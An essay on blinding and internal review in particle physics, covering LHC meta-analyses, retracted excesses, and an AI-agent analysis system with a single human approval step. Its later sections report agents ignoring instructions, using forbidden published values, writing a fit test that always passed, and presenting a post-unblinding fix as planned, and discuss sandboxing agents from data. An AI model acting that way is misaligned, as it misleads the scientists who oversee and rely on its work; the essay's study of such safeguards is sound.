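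CMS found a second excess, of 3.2 standard deviations, in decays to two Z bosons. Combined with the photon excess, this brought the significance to 5.0 standard deviations. Preposterous Universe's *Unblinding the Higgs* (2013) traces the rumours about the result that spread in June 2012, before the announcement, to internal CMS meetings. ATLAS did not have its first successful combination until 25 June, so some of its physicists may have heard about the CMS result while they were still working on theirs.

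## Errors the review has caught and missed

The review is better judged by how many wrong results it stops and how many it lets through than by the discovery of the Higgs boson. The Higgs boson was real, so CMS would probably have found it under a laxer review too. Outsiders can study only the wrong results that get through, because errors that reviewers catch before approval stay in internal notes.

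### What insiders report

Junk and Lyons write that internal review often catches simple mistakes, such as a calibration factor that nobody applied, and more complex ones, such as cuts that analysts adjusted after looking at the data. At CDF, working groups frequently pointed out flaws in logic and data handling, and the review by the whole collaboration sometimes found more. They give no figures, and they make the point while explaining why outsiders who reanalyse an experiment's data can easily go wrong. Insiders making that argument have some reason to rate their own checks highly.

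Reviewers can plausibly catch calibration errors. Suppose a search expects 20 background events, but the analysts forget to scale the simulation to the control region, so their estimate stays at 25. A signal of 10 events then looks like an excess of 5. Any reviewer who looks at the control region will see that the simulation doesn't match the data. Adjusted cuts leave less evidence, so reviewers may catch only a small fraction of them.

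Analyses are also checked before the formal review. In the comments on Woit's blog post *This Week's Rumor* (2011), an anonymous reader who claimed to work on ATLAS wrote that a working group of around 30 people discusses every part of a major measurement before it reaches its review board, and that two or three of them may have worked on electron identification alone. If the board then finds few errors, that may be because the earlier checks caught them.

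Isolating the effect of the review would require comparing similar analyses with and without it, or planting errors in analysis notes and counting how many the reviewers find. No known study has done either. The best substitute is to check whether published results scatter as much as their stated uncertainties imply.

### Counts that scatter too little

If the approved background predictions are right and there are no new particles, the observed counts should scatter around the predictions by a known amount. More scatter than that would mean that errors got through the review, and less would mean that the stated uncertainties are too large.

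Nachman and Rudelius (2012), in *Evidence for Conservatism in LHC SUSY Searches*, tested this on searches for supersymmetry, a theory that gives every known particle a partner. They took the 14 journal papers on the full 2011 data, seven from each collaboration, and picked 137 signal regions that overlapped as little as possible. For each region they calculated a p-value, the probability that background alone would give at least the observed count. These p-values should be spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, apart from a correction for regions with very few events.

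The actual distribution of p-values differed from the expected one (χ² of 20.0 for 9 degrees of freedom, a probability of 0.018). The number of p-values between 0.2 and 0.8 was 2.8 standard deviations above expectation, so there were too few large excesses and deficits.

Overstated uncertainties would have this effect. Suppose analysts predict 20 ± 4 background events, but the real uncertainty is 2.4. They would expect the counts to scatter by √(20 + 4²) = 6 events, but the actual scatter would be √(20 + 2.4²) = 5.1. About 32% of the p-values would then be below 0.2 or above 0.8, instead of the expected 40%. In 137 such regions, that makes 44 results instead of 55, a shortfall of 1.9 standard deviations.

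Nachman and Rudelius consider overestimated uncertainties the most probable cause of the discrepancy. They are cautious because they had already seen the distribution when they chose the tests that point to this cause. They also had to ignore uncertainties that several regions share, such as those from the detector, and this may make the discrepancy look more significant than it is.

Nachman and Rudelius's second study, *A Meta-analysis of the 8 TeV ATLAS and CMS SUSY Searches* (2014), covers 29 papers on the 2012 data and only partly agrees with their first. It included 124 signal regions from ATLAS and 325 from CMS, according to Nachman's thesis, *Investigating the Quantum Properties of Jets* (2016). This time there were about as many clear excesses as expected, but there were too few clear deficits, by 1.65 standard deviations at ATLAS and 2.77 at CMS. A clear deficit is a count so low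 that background alone would produce it less than 10% of the time.

Overstated uncertainties alone should make both clear excesses and clear deficits rare. Nachman and Rudelius leave three explanations open: the uncertainties may not follow the assumed bell curves, the estimation methods may put the background too low, or new particles may have added events. The last looks less likely now, since later searches have found no new particles. Two modest errors together would be enough to explain the results. If the real background in the example averages 21 events instead of 20, and the real uncertainty is 2.4 instead of 4, clear excesses occur about 10% of the time and clear deficits less than 5%.

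Two later studies used upper limits instead of counts. When a search finds no signal, the collaboration publishes an upper limit, which is the largest signal rate the data still allow, next to the limit expected without a signal. Readers take the two bands around the expected limit to contain the observed limit 68% and 95% of the time. Açıksöz, Çark and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of LHC Results*, read the limits off the published plots. Sahin and Özcan (2026), in *An Updated Meta-Analysis of LHC Exotic Physics Results*, repeated this for newer papers and estimated the uncertainties more carefully.

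| Study | Searches | Limits in the 68% band | Limits in the 95% band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Açıksöz and colleagues | 56 papers, 2016–2018 | ATLAS 69%, CMS 74% | ATLAS 96%, CMS 95% |
| Sahin and Özcan | 55 papers, 2020–2025 | ATLAS 73 ± 8%, CMS 66 ± 4% | ATLAS 99.2 ± 0.4%, CMS 95 ± 2% |

CMS had somewhat wide bands in the older papers and accurate ones in the newer papers, while the reverse was true of ATLAS, so neither experiment has been consistently conservative by this measure. Bands can also look too wide because a search expects few events. In simulations by Sahin and Özcan, 92% of the limits fell in the inner band when the search expected a single background event. They think small counts explain part of the ATLAS result, but small counts mainly make unusually strong limits rare, and ATLAS has almost no limits beyond either edge of the outer band. They conclude that the bands are probably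 also too wide, either because analysts overstated their uncertainties or because some calculated the expected limit after fitting the observed data.

None of the four studies found clear evidence of too much scatter, so badly wrong background predictions are unlikely to be common in published searches. Widespread tuning towards a signal should also have produced a surplus of small p-values. Neither study by Nachman and Rudelius found one, although overstated uncertainties could hide a small surplus. Measurements of particle properties have a worse record. Bailey's work on repeated measurements, cited by Junk and Lyons, found many consistent results but also a long tail of highly discrepant ones.

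### Why uncertainties grow under review

Reviewers have more reason to object to an uncertainty that is too small than to one that is too large. If analysts state 5% when the true uncertainty is 20%, the collaboration may mistake an ordinary fluctuation for a discovery and publish it under thousands of names. If they overstate the uncertainty, the collaboration publishes a weaker limit and probably nobody notices the error. Analysts who want permission to unblind can also end a long argument about an uncertainty by enlarging it.

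Validation tests can also inflate the uncertainty when reviewers react to a chance disagreement. In the earlier example, the analysts predicted 50 ± 6 events and found 58, which is well within the expected scatter. A cautious reviewer may still ask them to add a 16% uncertainty to cover the difference. Combined with the original 12%, this gives √(12² + 16²) = 20%, and the prediction in the signal region changes from 20 ± 2.4 to 20 ± 4. If the data had matched the prediction exactly, probably no one would have asked them to go below 12%.

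Junk and Lyons write that when a collaboration needs a preliminary result quickly, physicists prefer to overestimate its uncertainties and intend to reduce them with further work.

In the example, raising the uncertainty from ± 2.4 to ± 4 lowers the expected significance of a 10-event signal from 1.8 standard deviations to 1.5, so the search is more likely to miss a real particle. Overestimated uncertainties also affect physicists who reuse the results. *Artificial Proto-Modelling* (2020), which looks for hints of new particles across many LHC searches, describes its p-value as conservative because the searches may have overestimated their background uncertainties. A result with a large uncertainty is also harder to contradict, so a good record of confirmation can be partly due to overestimated uncertainties.

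### Three claims that went away

Averages over many searches show little about how a particular error gets past review. Three well-known claims failed for different reasons, and a stricter review would have helped with only some of them. The third came from LHCb, an LHC experiment that specialises in particles containing bottom quarks.

| | ATLAS memo | 750 GeV excess | LHCb ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
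| First reported | April 2011, by a leak | December 2015 | March 2021 |
| Significance in standard deviations | 4 | ATLAS 3.6, CMS 2.6 before allowing for the range searched | 3.1 |
| Collaboration's approval | No | Yes, from both | Yes |
| What happened | No excess in a larger sample, May 2011 | No excess in new data, August 2016 | Agreement with the standard model after reanalysis, December 2022 |

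#### The leaked memo

In April 2011, someone anonymously posted the abstract of an internal ATLAS note on Woit's blog. Its four authors reported a peak at 115 GeV in the combined mass of photon pairs, where a Higgs boson might appear. The peak was about 30 times larger than the standard model predicted for a Higgs boson. Readers who claimed to be ATLAS members said that any member can circulate such a note and that no reviewer had checked this one.

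ATLAS replied 17 days after the date of the note with *Update of Background Studies in the Search for the Higgs Boson* (2011), which did not mention the leak. The new study had about twice as much data, so a real signal of 4 standard deviations should have grown to about 4 × √(132/63.5) = 5.8. ATLAS found no excess with its own selection or with others it tried. It counted 291 events in the 2011 data and had expected 301 ± 72. That agreement is weak evidence, because a sizeable peak could fit within an uncertainty of 72 events. The mass distribution is stronger evidence, because the earlier bump at 115 GeV had become a deficit, as the CMS physicist Tommaso Dorigo pointed out on Science 2.0.

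Dorigo also noted that ATLAS had already shown much of the memo's data at a conference. The conference plot also had a small bump, but it agreed with the estimated background. This suggests that an independent background estimate would have been the most useful check. Someone who had seen the note called its background estimate crude, though the comment is anonymous and Woit quotes it from another site.

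A sensitivity check would also have raised doubts. If a signal 30 times the predicted size reached 4 standard deviations, a normal Higgs boson would have reached only about 0.13. Andrew Lankford, ATLAS's deputy spokesperson, told Science News in *Rumors of a Higgs discovery are just that* that ATLAS would need much more data to see the Higgs boson in this way. The analysts could also have fixed their selection on the 2010 data and tested it on the 2011 data alone. The memo never became an ATLAS result, but it is unclear whether reviewers rejected it or the new data answered the question first.

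#### The 750 GeV excess

In December 2015, ATLAS and CMS both presented an excess of photon pairs with a combined mass near 750 GeV. Each had reviewed its analysis internally. The local significance, which applies to one mass chosen in advance, was 3.6 standard deviations for ATLAS and 2.6 for CMS. The global significance, which allows for the whole range of masses searched, was about 2.0 for ATLAS and at most 1.2 for CMS.

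*On the Statistical Interpretation of Discoveries in LHC Data* (Chekanov and Weik, 2026) cites an ATLAS search in which a local significance of 2.8 fell to a global significance of 0.5 after correction for the many places a signal could have appeared. The paper adds that the global figure usually covers only one mass distribution, although the experiments look at many.

Physicists took the 750 GeV excess seriously mainly because two experiments saw it at about the same mass. If CMS had looked only where ATLAS had its excess, background alone would have produced an excess of at least 2.6 standard deviations about once in 200 tries. Theorists wrote hundreds of papers on possible explanations. In 2016, each experiment collected roughly four times as much data as it had before. A real signal that first appeared at 3.6 standard deviations should have reached about 7 in the new data, but neither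 experiment found an excess at 750 GeV.

No check before unblinding could have prevented this fluctuation, because correct analyses still produce them. Reviewers would have done harm by holding the result back because it looked wrong. The useful safeguards were the global significance and new data. Both experiments published the global significance, and neither claimed a discovery.

Excesses of this size should turn up now and then. Chekanov and Weik think there may even be too few large ones, because ATLAS and CMS have published no local excess of 4.5 standard deviations or more. They estimate a 16% probability (a global significance of about 1) that chance would produce one among 28 independent mass distributions, and they suggest that detector uncertainties, correlations between distributions and blinding may explain why there are none. But they put the probability for 5 standard deviations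 at 0.3 to 0.6% (a global significance of 2.5 to 2.8). Chance reaches 4.5 about twelve times as often as 5, so this second estimate implies a probability of roughly 3 to 7% for 4.5, rather than 16%. The lack of such excesses is therefore less surprising than they suggest, unless there are many more than 28 independent distributions.

#### Electrons and muons at LHCb

LHCb measured how often a B meson decays into a kaon and two muons, compared with a kaon and two electrons. The standard model predicts a ratio very close to 1. In March 2021, LHCb reported 0.846, with an uncertainty of about 0.04. In December 2022, it reanalysed the data and obtained 0.949 ± 0.05, which agrees with the prediction.

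LHCb attributed most of the change to how it treated other particles misidentified as electrons. These particles add false events to the electron count, which lowers the ratio. If they caused the whole shift, about one in nine of the events that LHCb counted as electron decays in 2021 was false (1 − 0.846/0.949 = 0.11).

LHCb had tested its method on a much more common decay, in which the two electrons or muons come from a particle called the J/ψ. The ratio for this decay should also be 1, and LHCb found 0.98 ± 0.02. Junk and Lyons call such a known signal a standard candle. But this test is insensitive to a small number of false electrons. A hundred of them would make up 10% of a sample of 1000 events and only 0.1% of a sample of 100,000.

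Hiding the ratio would not have helped either, because blinding does not remove false electrons. Tightening the electron requirements step by step would have been a more useful check. If the ratio had risen each time, reviewers would have had reason to suspect that the sample contained false electrons. They could also have asked for an estimate of this background from real events that narrowly failed the requirements. The 2022 analysis used both stricter requirements and a better estimate from data.

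### Group-think and outside referees

LHCb's 2021 measurement largely applied its 2019 method to a larger data set. Reviewers who had already accepted the electron selection probably had little reason to question it. Junk and Lyons warn of this kind of "group-think", in which a collaboration repeats the same arguments to itself until nobody tests them. Members who still disagree can take their names off a paper, but Junk and Lyons say disagreements rarely get that far.

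Journal referees can help because they have not heard those arguments. Many belong to rival collaborations, so they know the methods and have no share in the result. Junk and Lyons report that referees sometimes find problems that thousands of authors may have missed. But referees normally see only the paper, and only after unblinding. The 2021 LHCb paper passed peer review at *Nature Physics* with the misjudged background still in it, and LHCb later found the problem itself.

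Rival collaborations can check more of each other's work when they combine their results. Members of each experiment usually run the combination with their own methods and compare the answers, which can expose mistakes in the files they exchange. The comparison would not reveal an error in method that both sides share.

Separate experiments have shared such errors before. In 2003, four experiments reported a particle made of five quarks, with significances of 4 to 5 standard deviations, and six more reported evidence for it over the next couple of years. Other studies, many with far more events, did not find the particle, including one that repeated an original experiment with the same reaction and beam energy. Junk and Lyons list poor background estimates, selections made without blinding, and bad luck among the possible reasons for the false results.

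## An AI analysis system with one human approval step

Just Furnish Context (JFC) is a system of AI agents that carries out a particle physics analysis and reviews it much as a large collaboration would. Only one step, unblinding, needs a person's approval. Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues first described the system in March 2026 in *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* and added new results in June.

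The team, from MIT and CERN, ran JFC on public data. Five of the six analyses in the revised paper use collisions from ALEPH, one of the experiments at LEP, and the sixth measures the Higgs boson with CMS data. Moreno and colleagues present the analyses as evidence of what the system can do, not as physics results, and warn on the project's website that neither peer reviewers nor a collaboration has reviewed them.

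### How the agents divide the work

A physicist starts a run with a written prompt. An agent called the orchestrator then passes the work to other agents, phase by phase, and writes no analysis code itself. One executor agent does most of the physics. Each agent starts with no memory of earlier phases and receives only the documents it needs, so reviewers may miss anything the executor didn't write down.

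| Phase | Main work | Review |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Strategy | Plan the selection, backgrounds and uncertainties, and define what to hide | Four agents |
| 2. Exploration | Inspect the data and the literature | The executor itself and a plot validator |
| 3. Processing | Apply the selection, build control and validation regions, run closure tests | One reviewer and the plot validator |
| 4a. Expected results | Fit Asimov datasets, inject signals, write the first full analysis note | Three reviewers, two validators and an arbiter |
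| 4b. Partial unblinding | Fit 10% of the signal-region data | The same panel, then a person |
| 4c. Full unblinding | Fit all the data | One reviewer and the plot validator |
| 5. Documentation | Finish the figures and the note | The full panel and the arbiter |

The first look at the full data gets one of the lightest reviews. The full panel returns to review the final note, but the protocol doesn't require a second human approval. At CMS, after unblinding, the three-boson team had to defend its result to the ARC and then to the whole collaboration. Moreno and colleagues do say that any result from JFC would need the same scrutiny before it counted as science.

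### The reviewers and the arbiter

Moreno and colleagues compare the physics reviewer agent to a member of the ARC. The agent sees only the original prompt and the document under review. JFC withholds the methodology, the conventions, the checklists and all earlier review comments, so the agent has to judge the physics as an outside referee would. This is a sensible defence against group-think, because a reviewer with the checklist may look only for what is on it, but it protects less well against mistakes the model itself tends to make, since the executor, the reviewers and the arbiter all run on Anthropic's Claude Opus.

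The critical reviewer does read the methodology and the conventions. It compares the analysis with the conventions row by row, looks for anything missing that a competing group would have included, and checks whether a later phase has broken something that worked earlier. A third agent, the constructive reviewer, suggests improvements such as extra cross-checks. Reviewers grade each problem A if it blocks the analysis, B if it weakens it, and C if it is a matter of style.

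The plot validator checks figures with code instead of looking at them. Some of its findings are red flags, which automatically become grade A:

- negative event counts, or efficiencies outside the range from 0 to 1
- a ratio of data to simulation below 0.2 or above 5 in a control region
- a prediction with no uncertainty, or an uncertainty above 100%
- a fit that fails to converge, or a χ² of more than 5 per degree of freedom
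- a pull of more than 3

The arbiter then reads every review and the document itself. It settles disagreements in writing and can add problems that the reviewers missed. It passes the analysis, sends it back for another round, or refers a fundamental problem to a person or an earlier phase. It may not downgrade a red flag, no matter how good the executor's explanation is.

That rule is useful because an agent that writes fluently can probably find an excuse for almost any failed check. But the thresholds catch only gross errors. With 400 events in a control region, the simulation could predict anything from 80 to 2000 without raising a red flag, although a milder check would catch predictions below 200 or above 800. With nine degrees of freedom, the χ² would have to exceed 45 to raise one, which would happen about once in a million times with a correct model.

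The agents did catch subtler mistakes. One ALEPH analysis measured the Lund jet plane, a map of how particles branch off inside a jet. The first draft claimed that the data excluded several standard simulation programs "at high significance". The automated review found that the draft had oversimplified how the systematic uncertainties were correlated, and the final version omitted the claim.

### What the approver receives

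JFC's agents work under a standing instruction to "never access signal region data until explicitly told unblinding is approved". Moreno and colleagues report that agents tend to ignore instructions buried in a long context, so an instruction alone is a weak safeguard. Until phase 4b, all signal fits use Asimov datasets, and plots of the signal region omit the data or show artificial data.

The executor then opens a random 10% of the signal-region data, which can reveal a gross error but shows little about a small signal. JFC fixes the random seed, so the agent gets the same 10% every time it repeats this step. If it drew a new 10% each time, five rounds of revision would expose about 41% of the data (1 − 0.9⁵).

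An agent called the note-writer updates the analysis note and fills in a checklist with seven items:

1. The background model passes its closure tests in all validation regions.
2. The agents have evaluated the systematic uncertainties, and the fit is stable.
3. The expected results make physical sense.
4. The fit recovers injected signals.
5. The 10% sample shows no unexpected problems.
6. The arbiter has passed the analysis.
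7. The draft note is ready for publication apart from the full results.

ATLAS and CMS reviewers make most of these checks. The list doesn't cover freezing the selection and the code, or what the agent may change after unblinding.

Once the panel has passed phase 4b, the system stops. The approver receives a summary of the note, the checklist with a pass or fail for each item, the arbiter's decision and any minor problems that remain. The request also gives the main results from the 10% sample, including the goodness of fit and notable pulls, and says where to find all the files. The approver can:

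- approve, which lets the executor fit all the data
- request changes, which sends the analysis back to phase 4b, through another review and then to the approver again
- halt the analysis, which can resume only after a person has dealt with the stated concerns

Someone in a hurry could approve after reading only the summary. The decisions most likely to need an expert are somewhere in the full note, which should be 50 to 100 pages long.

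### Nine numbers to compare

Moreno and colleagues compared nine of the agents' results with published values. Eight agree to within two standard deviations.

| Quantity | Agents' result | Published value | Difference in standard deviations | Agents' uncertainty divided by published one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z mass (GeV) | 91.164 ± 0.040 | 91.1885 ± 0.0031 | −0.6 | 13 |
| Z width (GeV) | 2.451 ± 0.012 | 2.4951 ± 0.0043 | −3.4 | 2.9 |
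| Peak rate of Z decays to hadrons (nb) | 42.5 ± 0.7 | 41.56 ± 0.06 | +1.3 | 12 |
| Number of light neutrino types | 2.86 ± 0.17 | 2.984 ± 0.008 | −0.7 | 21 |
| Share of hadronic Z decays to bottom quarks | 0.214 ± 0.023 | 0.2158 ± 0.0014 | −0.1 | 16 |
| Forward-backward asymmetry of bottom quarks | 0.070 ± 0.025 | 0.093 ± 0.005 | −0.9 | 5 |
| Weak mixing angle (sin²θ) | 0.237 ± 0.005 | 0.2330 ± 0.0009 | +0.8 | 5 |
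| Strong coupling | 0.106 ± 0.020 | 0.1180 ± 0.0009 | −0.6 | 22 |
| Higgs signal strength | 1.20 ± 1.13 | 1.01 ± 0.41 | +0.2 | 2.8 |

Most of this agreement was easy to reach because the agents' uncertainties are so large. Their uncertainty on the strong coupling is 22 times the published one, so their result could be almost 10% too low and still count as agreeing. Moreno and colleagues warn against reading too much into such cases. The one LEP quantity the agents got wrong, the Z width, is also the only one for which they claimed a precision within a factor of three of the published precision.

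In their note, the agents trace that error to a selection efficiency that varied with the beam energy and that they had corrected imperfectly. They identified the problem but didn't solve it, which Moreno and colleagues call the most characteristic feature of how the agents work. The error also shows that the agents did not adjust every result until it matched the literature.

Each analysis took roughly ten hours, on a subscription costing about $200 a month. Moreno (2026) gave the same figure in a September talk, *From Prompts to Publications*. The ATLAS search in the earlier example took sixteen months from its first editorial board meeting to permission to unblind. This comparison favors the agents, because they mostly repeated known measurements with data that others had already prepared.

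Moreno and colleagues also repeated the Higgs measurement with two other models, using the same prompt and data. A system based on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found a signal near or somewhat above the prediction, while Claude Fable 5 found a slightly negative one. All three results agree within their large uncertainties. Each model ran only once, so nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the model rather than chance variation between runs. But since all three analyzed the same collisions, the spread must come from the agents' choices, and blinding is supposed to keep the result from influencing those choices.

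### The Higgs measurement that changed

The Higgs measurement is the closest of the six to an LHC search. The agents looked for Higgs bosons that decay into two tau leptons, one of which produces a muon and the other a narrow spray of hadrons. They selected 27,240 events and sorted them into three categories. Neutrinos carry away some of the energy, so there is no sharp mass peak. The agents instead trained a classifier to score how closely each event resembled a Higgs decay, and fitted the distribution of the scores.

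The first fit to the full data gave a signal strength of μ = 0.34 ± 1.20, where the standard model predicts 1. The agent had taken the size of one background, pairs of top quarks, from simulation, with an arbitrary uncertainty of ±35%. It had also measured this background in control regions, by selecting events with a jet from a bottom quark, but had not used that measurement in the fit. When the agent included it, the estimated background fell to 0.653 ± 0.078 times the simulated amount. With fewer events attributed to background, the signal strength rose to 1.20 ± 1.13.

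The correction was good because a measurement with an uncertainty of 12% is better than a guess of 35%. Moreno and colleagues say the agent found and fixed the problem itself.

#### What the approver could have seen

The approver could have found the ±35% in the files, but the approval request would not necessarily have drawn attention to it. The top-quark measurement is 35% below the simulation, which is a pull of only 1 if the starting uncertainty is also 35%. The automatic checks probably wouldn't have flagged the difference either. Top-quark pairs make up 56% to 80% of events in the three control regions, so if the other backgrounds were right, the data would have been about 19% to 28% below the simulation, well inside the permitted range.

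A physicist who looked at the control regions would have been more likely to notice the problem. The data were below the simulation in all three, and any convener would ask why the analysts had not corrected for this. A ranking of uncertainties would also have helped. The drop from 1.20 to 1.13 suggests that the guess contributed about √(1.20² − 1.13²) = 0.40 to the uncertainty on μ, which is large enough that a reviewer should ask about it.

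The agent may have gotten the top-quark background wrong because the physicists' prompt doesn't mention top quarks. Moreno and colleagues describe their prompts as short statements of the goal and the location of the data, but the Higgs prompt also includes expert guidance on two other difficult backgrounds. They told the agent to estimate the background from W bosons using real data and to put an uncertainty of 10 to 15% on the Z background.

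#### Whether the change needed new approval

JFC's protocol does not send such a change back to the approver. Moreno and colleagues report how long people took to review the analyses after unblinding, but such a review is not the same as a formal decision to allow a new method.

ATLAS and CMS have no public rule for this case, but a CMS team would have had to justify the change to the ARC and the collaboration. Lyons's exception for obvious mistakes would probably cover the change, though Junk and Lyons would no longer call the analysis fully blind.

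Under STAR's rules, the answer would depend on what the agent had planned. If the agent's strategy document included a top-quark control region in the fit, leaving it out was an unintended departure from the plan, which STAR lets analysts correct. If the document specified the ±35%, the agent changed its method after seeing the result, which STAR would not allow.

STAR would also have required reporting the uncorrected result alongside the new one. Moreno and colleagues give both values in their paper, the original 0.34 and the corrected 1.20. But the agents also condensed the analysis into a journal-style letter, which reports only 1.20 and presents the control regions as if they had been in the fit from the start.

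JFC-MIT, the project's page on the code-sharing site GitHub, lists a public repository for the Higgs analysis. JFC is supposed to log every phase, review verdict and human decision with a time stamp, so the repository is the place to look for evidence that the control-region measurement existed before unblinding. A measurement finished before anyone saw the signal region could not have been tuned to the result. The paper doesn't say when the measurement was finished, and it doesn't include the approver's comments.

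#### Why a good correction still weakens the blind

The agent looked for a mistake after seeing a low value. If the first fit had given 1.1, the agent might not have looked, and the ±35% might still be in the analysis.

Suppose an analysis contains two mistakes, one that lowers μ by 0.9 and one that raises it by 0.9. They cancel, so the first fit gives 0.3, the correct answer for those data. A team that expects 1 looks for reasons the value is low. It finds the first mistake, corrects it and gets 1.2, then stops because that is close to what it expected. The correction was justified, but the result is now 0.9 too high because the second mistake remains.

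The size of the shift is a small sign that a reviewer should have checked whether anything else changed between the two fits. When a fit gains one measurement and nothing else changes, its result typically moves by the 0.40 calculated above. This one moved by 0.86, and a shift that large should happen only a few percent of the time. The calculation is approximate because the uncertainties are not quite symmetrical.

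The change made little difference to the physics here. The first result was about 0.5 standard deviations from the published CMS value, and the second is within 0.2. Any result between about −1.4 and 3.4 would have agreed to within two standard deviations. In a more precise measurement, the same behaviour could make a real disagreement with the standard model look like a confirmation of it.

*Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a study with simulated collisions, shows a safer response to a surprising result. An agent working under human supervision found a striking effect in a sample of 1000 events. The effect became much smaller when the analysis was applied to a larger sample with its definitions frozen. With real data, a team can make this check only if it has kept some events in reserve or can wait for more.

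### A goodness-of-fit test that always passed

In the same Higgs analysis, the agent also made a mistake in a goodness-of-fit test it had written itself, so every fit looked nearly perfect, with a probability of about 0.99. It later switched to the standard test, which compares the fitted model with one that matches every bin exactly. The main fit then had a probability of 0.065, which narrowly passes if the threshold is 5%.

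Moreno and colleagues don't say whether the agent replaced the test before or after unblinding. If the agent replaced it after, the approver saw an excellent fit in the request even though the simulated top-quark background was about 50% larger than the measured one. All seven checklist items could have passed, because none requires checking that the tests themselves work.

A fit can be suspiciously good, because a correct test returns a p-value of 0.99 or more only once in a hundred fits. Two independent fits would both do so once in ten thousand. The red flags that Moreno and colleagues list cover bad fits but not ones that are too good. A reviewer could have exposed the faulty test in a few minutes by running it on a model with a deliberate mistake, such as a background half the right size, and checking that the fit failed.

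The agents rebuilt the finished Higgs fit in Combine, the CMS fitting program, and got 1.17 instead of 1.20, with the same significance. This is good evidence that the first program calculated the fit correctly, but it doesn't test whether the model was right. A rebuild of the earlier fit would presumably have confirmed 0.34 just as well.

Some contradictions remained after all the reviews. The letter gives the statistical uncertainty on μ as 0.23. A breakdown in the paper gives 0.45 for a larger data set with all systematic uncertainties removed, which would correspond to about 0.6 for the data the agents used. The two figures may rest on different definitions, but a reviewer should have asked for an explanation. The paper also calls top-quark pairs the dominant background, while the letter names Z bosons that decay to taus.

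### A physicist at every stage

In *Agentic AI*, Badea, Maggi and colleagues (2026) also had AI agents write all the code for an analysis of ALEPH data, but a physicist gave the agents feedback throughout. The analysis measured thrust, which describes how closely the particles from a collision line up along one axis, in about 1.3 million events. The physicist set a task, reviewed the agent's output and asked for improvements, which Badea and colleagues compare to advising a graduate student.

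The physicist had to approve the event selection, a key setting in the correction for detector effects, the method for combining the systematic uncertainties, the final figures, and the interpretation. Between these decisions, the physicist checked the number of events left after each cut against the published ALEPH analysis and inspected plots for anything odd. One plot showed too many events at a particular angle around the beam, and the physicist traced the excess to a region of the detector before letting the analysis continue.

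JFC is less likely to catch that kind of problem. Moreno and colleagues report that current agents struggle to inspect figures visually, and that some figures in their analyses are "fully nonsensical". A physicist who had to approve the treatment of uncertainties could also have questioned the ±35% in the Higgs analysis early on.

The disadvantage is that this procedure isn't blind. The agents had the published thrust measurement from the start, and the physicist compared the new result with it in 42 bins. Someone who sees the output at every stage can keep asking for improvements until it looks right. This is stopping bias, and agents make each round of changes faster. The bias matters less for thrust, a well-known property of common events, than it would in a search for a new particle.

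Nobody has tried both approaches on the same measurement, so it is unclear how many more errors continuous feedback catches. Neither approach provides an independent approver of the kind ATLAS and CMS require. Badea and colleagues had the physicist who guided the agents also approve the agents' work, and Moreno and colleagues describe their approver as the human supervisor.

An additional human review in JFC would be most useful at the end of phase 3 or phase 4a. By then the control regions, closure tests and list of uncertainties are available, but the signal region is still hidden. A physicist could then criticise the top-quark background as often as necessary without knowing which way the correction would move the result.

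## What an AI agent may know before approval

Approval before unblinding protects a result only if the outcome is still unknown when the reviewers decide. An AI agent can find the outcome early by reading the data, or its training data may already include a published value. Someone can also run the agent several times and keep the result they like best, and a reviewer who sees only one run would not notice.

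### Instructions and permissions

JFC instructs its agents to stay out of the signal region, but an agent that ignores the instruction can still open the file. Ye, Yuan and colleagues found in *ReplicationBench* (2025) that some agents used published values they had been told not to use. If the agent's account has no permission to read the file, the agent can't open it even if it ignores the instruction.

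ATLAS and CMS mostly rely on good faith too, but a physicist who looks at the blinded data early has a reputation to lose. It is also easier to restrict an agent's access, because an agent runs in a computing environment that someone sets up for one task, while physicists need the shared data for other work.

A rule can also fail by accident. *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026), a machine-learning study, planned to evaluate nothing until all sixty of its models had finished training. The software instead evaluated each model as it finished, so the researchers could see outcomes before they made a correction and reached a verdict. The paper discloses this and reports no resulting change to the scientific protocol, but the study had lost the protection that waiting was meant to provide.

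*An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) recommends keeping test data out of the agent's working directory, restricting the agent's file permissions or disabling its internet access. In that study, the test data was not in the directory until the agent had finished its search. Locking the local copy is not enough if the agent can download the same data from the internet, as it could in JFC's Higgs analysis, which used public CMS data.

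### A service that runs the frozen code

In the search that expects 20 background events, a stricter arrangement could work like this:

1. Someone outside the analysis splits the data. The agent gets the simulation, the control region and the validation region. The signal-region events go into separate storage that the agent's account cannot read.
2. The agent submits its finished code to a service. The service stores a copy and calculates a hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters even one character. The hash also covers the settings, the software versions and any trained classifier.
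3. The reviewers approve the version with that hash.
4. The service runs this version on the signal region, without internet access and without the language model. It returns only the outputs listed in the plan, such as the signal strength and its uncertainty.
5. The service records every request in a log that the agent cannot edit, including requests that failed or that it refused.

Running the code without the language model makes it harder for an agent to use a remembered result. *JockeyBench* (2026), which tests agents on forecasting horse races, points out that a remembered outcome would have to be written into the saved program, where an auditor could find it. Its audit of 431 runs looked for dates, race names and recalled results. In a physics analysis, an auditor could easily find a published signal strength typed into the code, but less easily a cut that the agent had tuned to reproduce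 that value.

The log is necessary because every answer reveals something. If the service told the agent only whether the count was above a number the agent chose, five answers would identify any count from 0 to 31. Reviewers should therefore approve a maximum number of runs as well as a version of the code.

Encryption is a simpler alternative. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) describes a study in which researchers encrypted the correct answers for their test data and decrypted them only after freezing a threshold. This guards against the temptation to look early, but if the agent can run the decryption command itself, the safeguard still relies more on the agent following instructions than on restricting its access.

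Splitting the data is harder when the signal region depends on the agent's own work. JFC's agents trained their own classifier for the Higgs analysis, so nobody could have known at the start which events would score highest. The safest solution would have been to withhold all the selected events and give the agents only the control regions.

### Results already in print

Restricting access to the data doesn't keep an agent blind if it can get the answer from a paper. In *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics*, researchers had an agent repeat a published study of simulated Higgs decays at a planned collider. The agent had a copy of that study on its computer. The researchers told it not to use the published numbers as targets, but set up no technical barrier. They fixed the method before formally comparing the results and changed nothing afterwards.

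All four results were within 2% of the published values, but the four event samples overlap, so this is weaker evidence than four independent agreements. The results would also be expected to agree if the agent had read the published values and kept looking for bugs until it came close. Freezing the method prevented tuning after the formal comparison, but not before it. The researchers forbade the agent to rescale its results to match a known answer, and they describe the test as "instruction-constrained rather than formally blinded".

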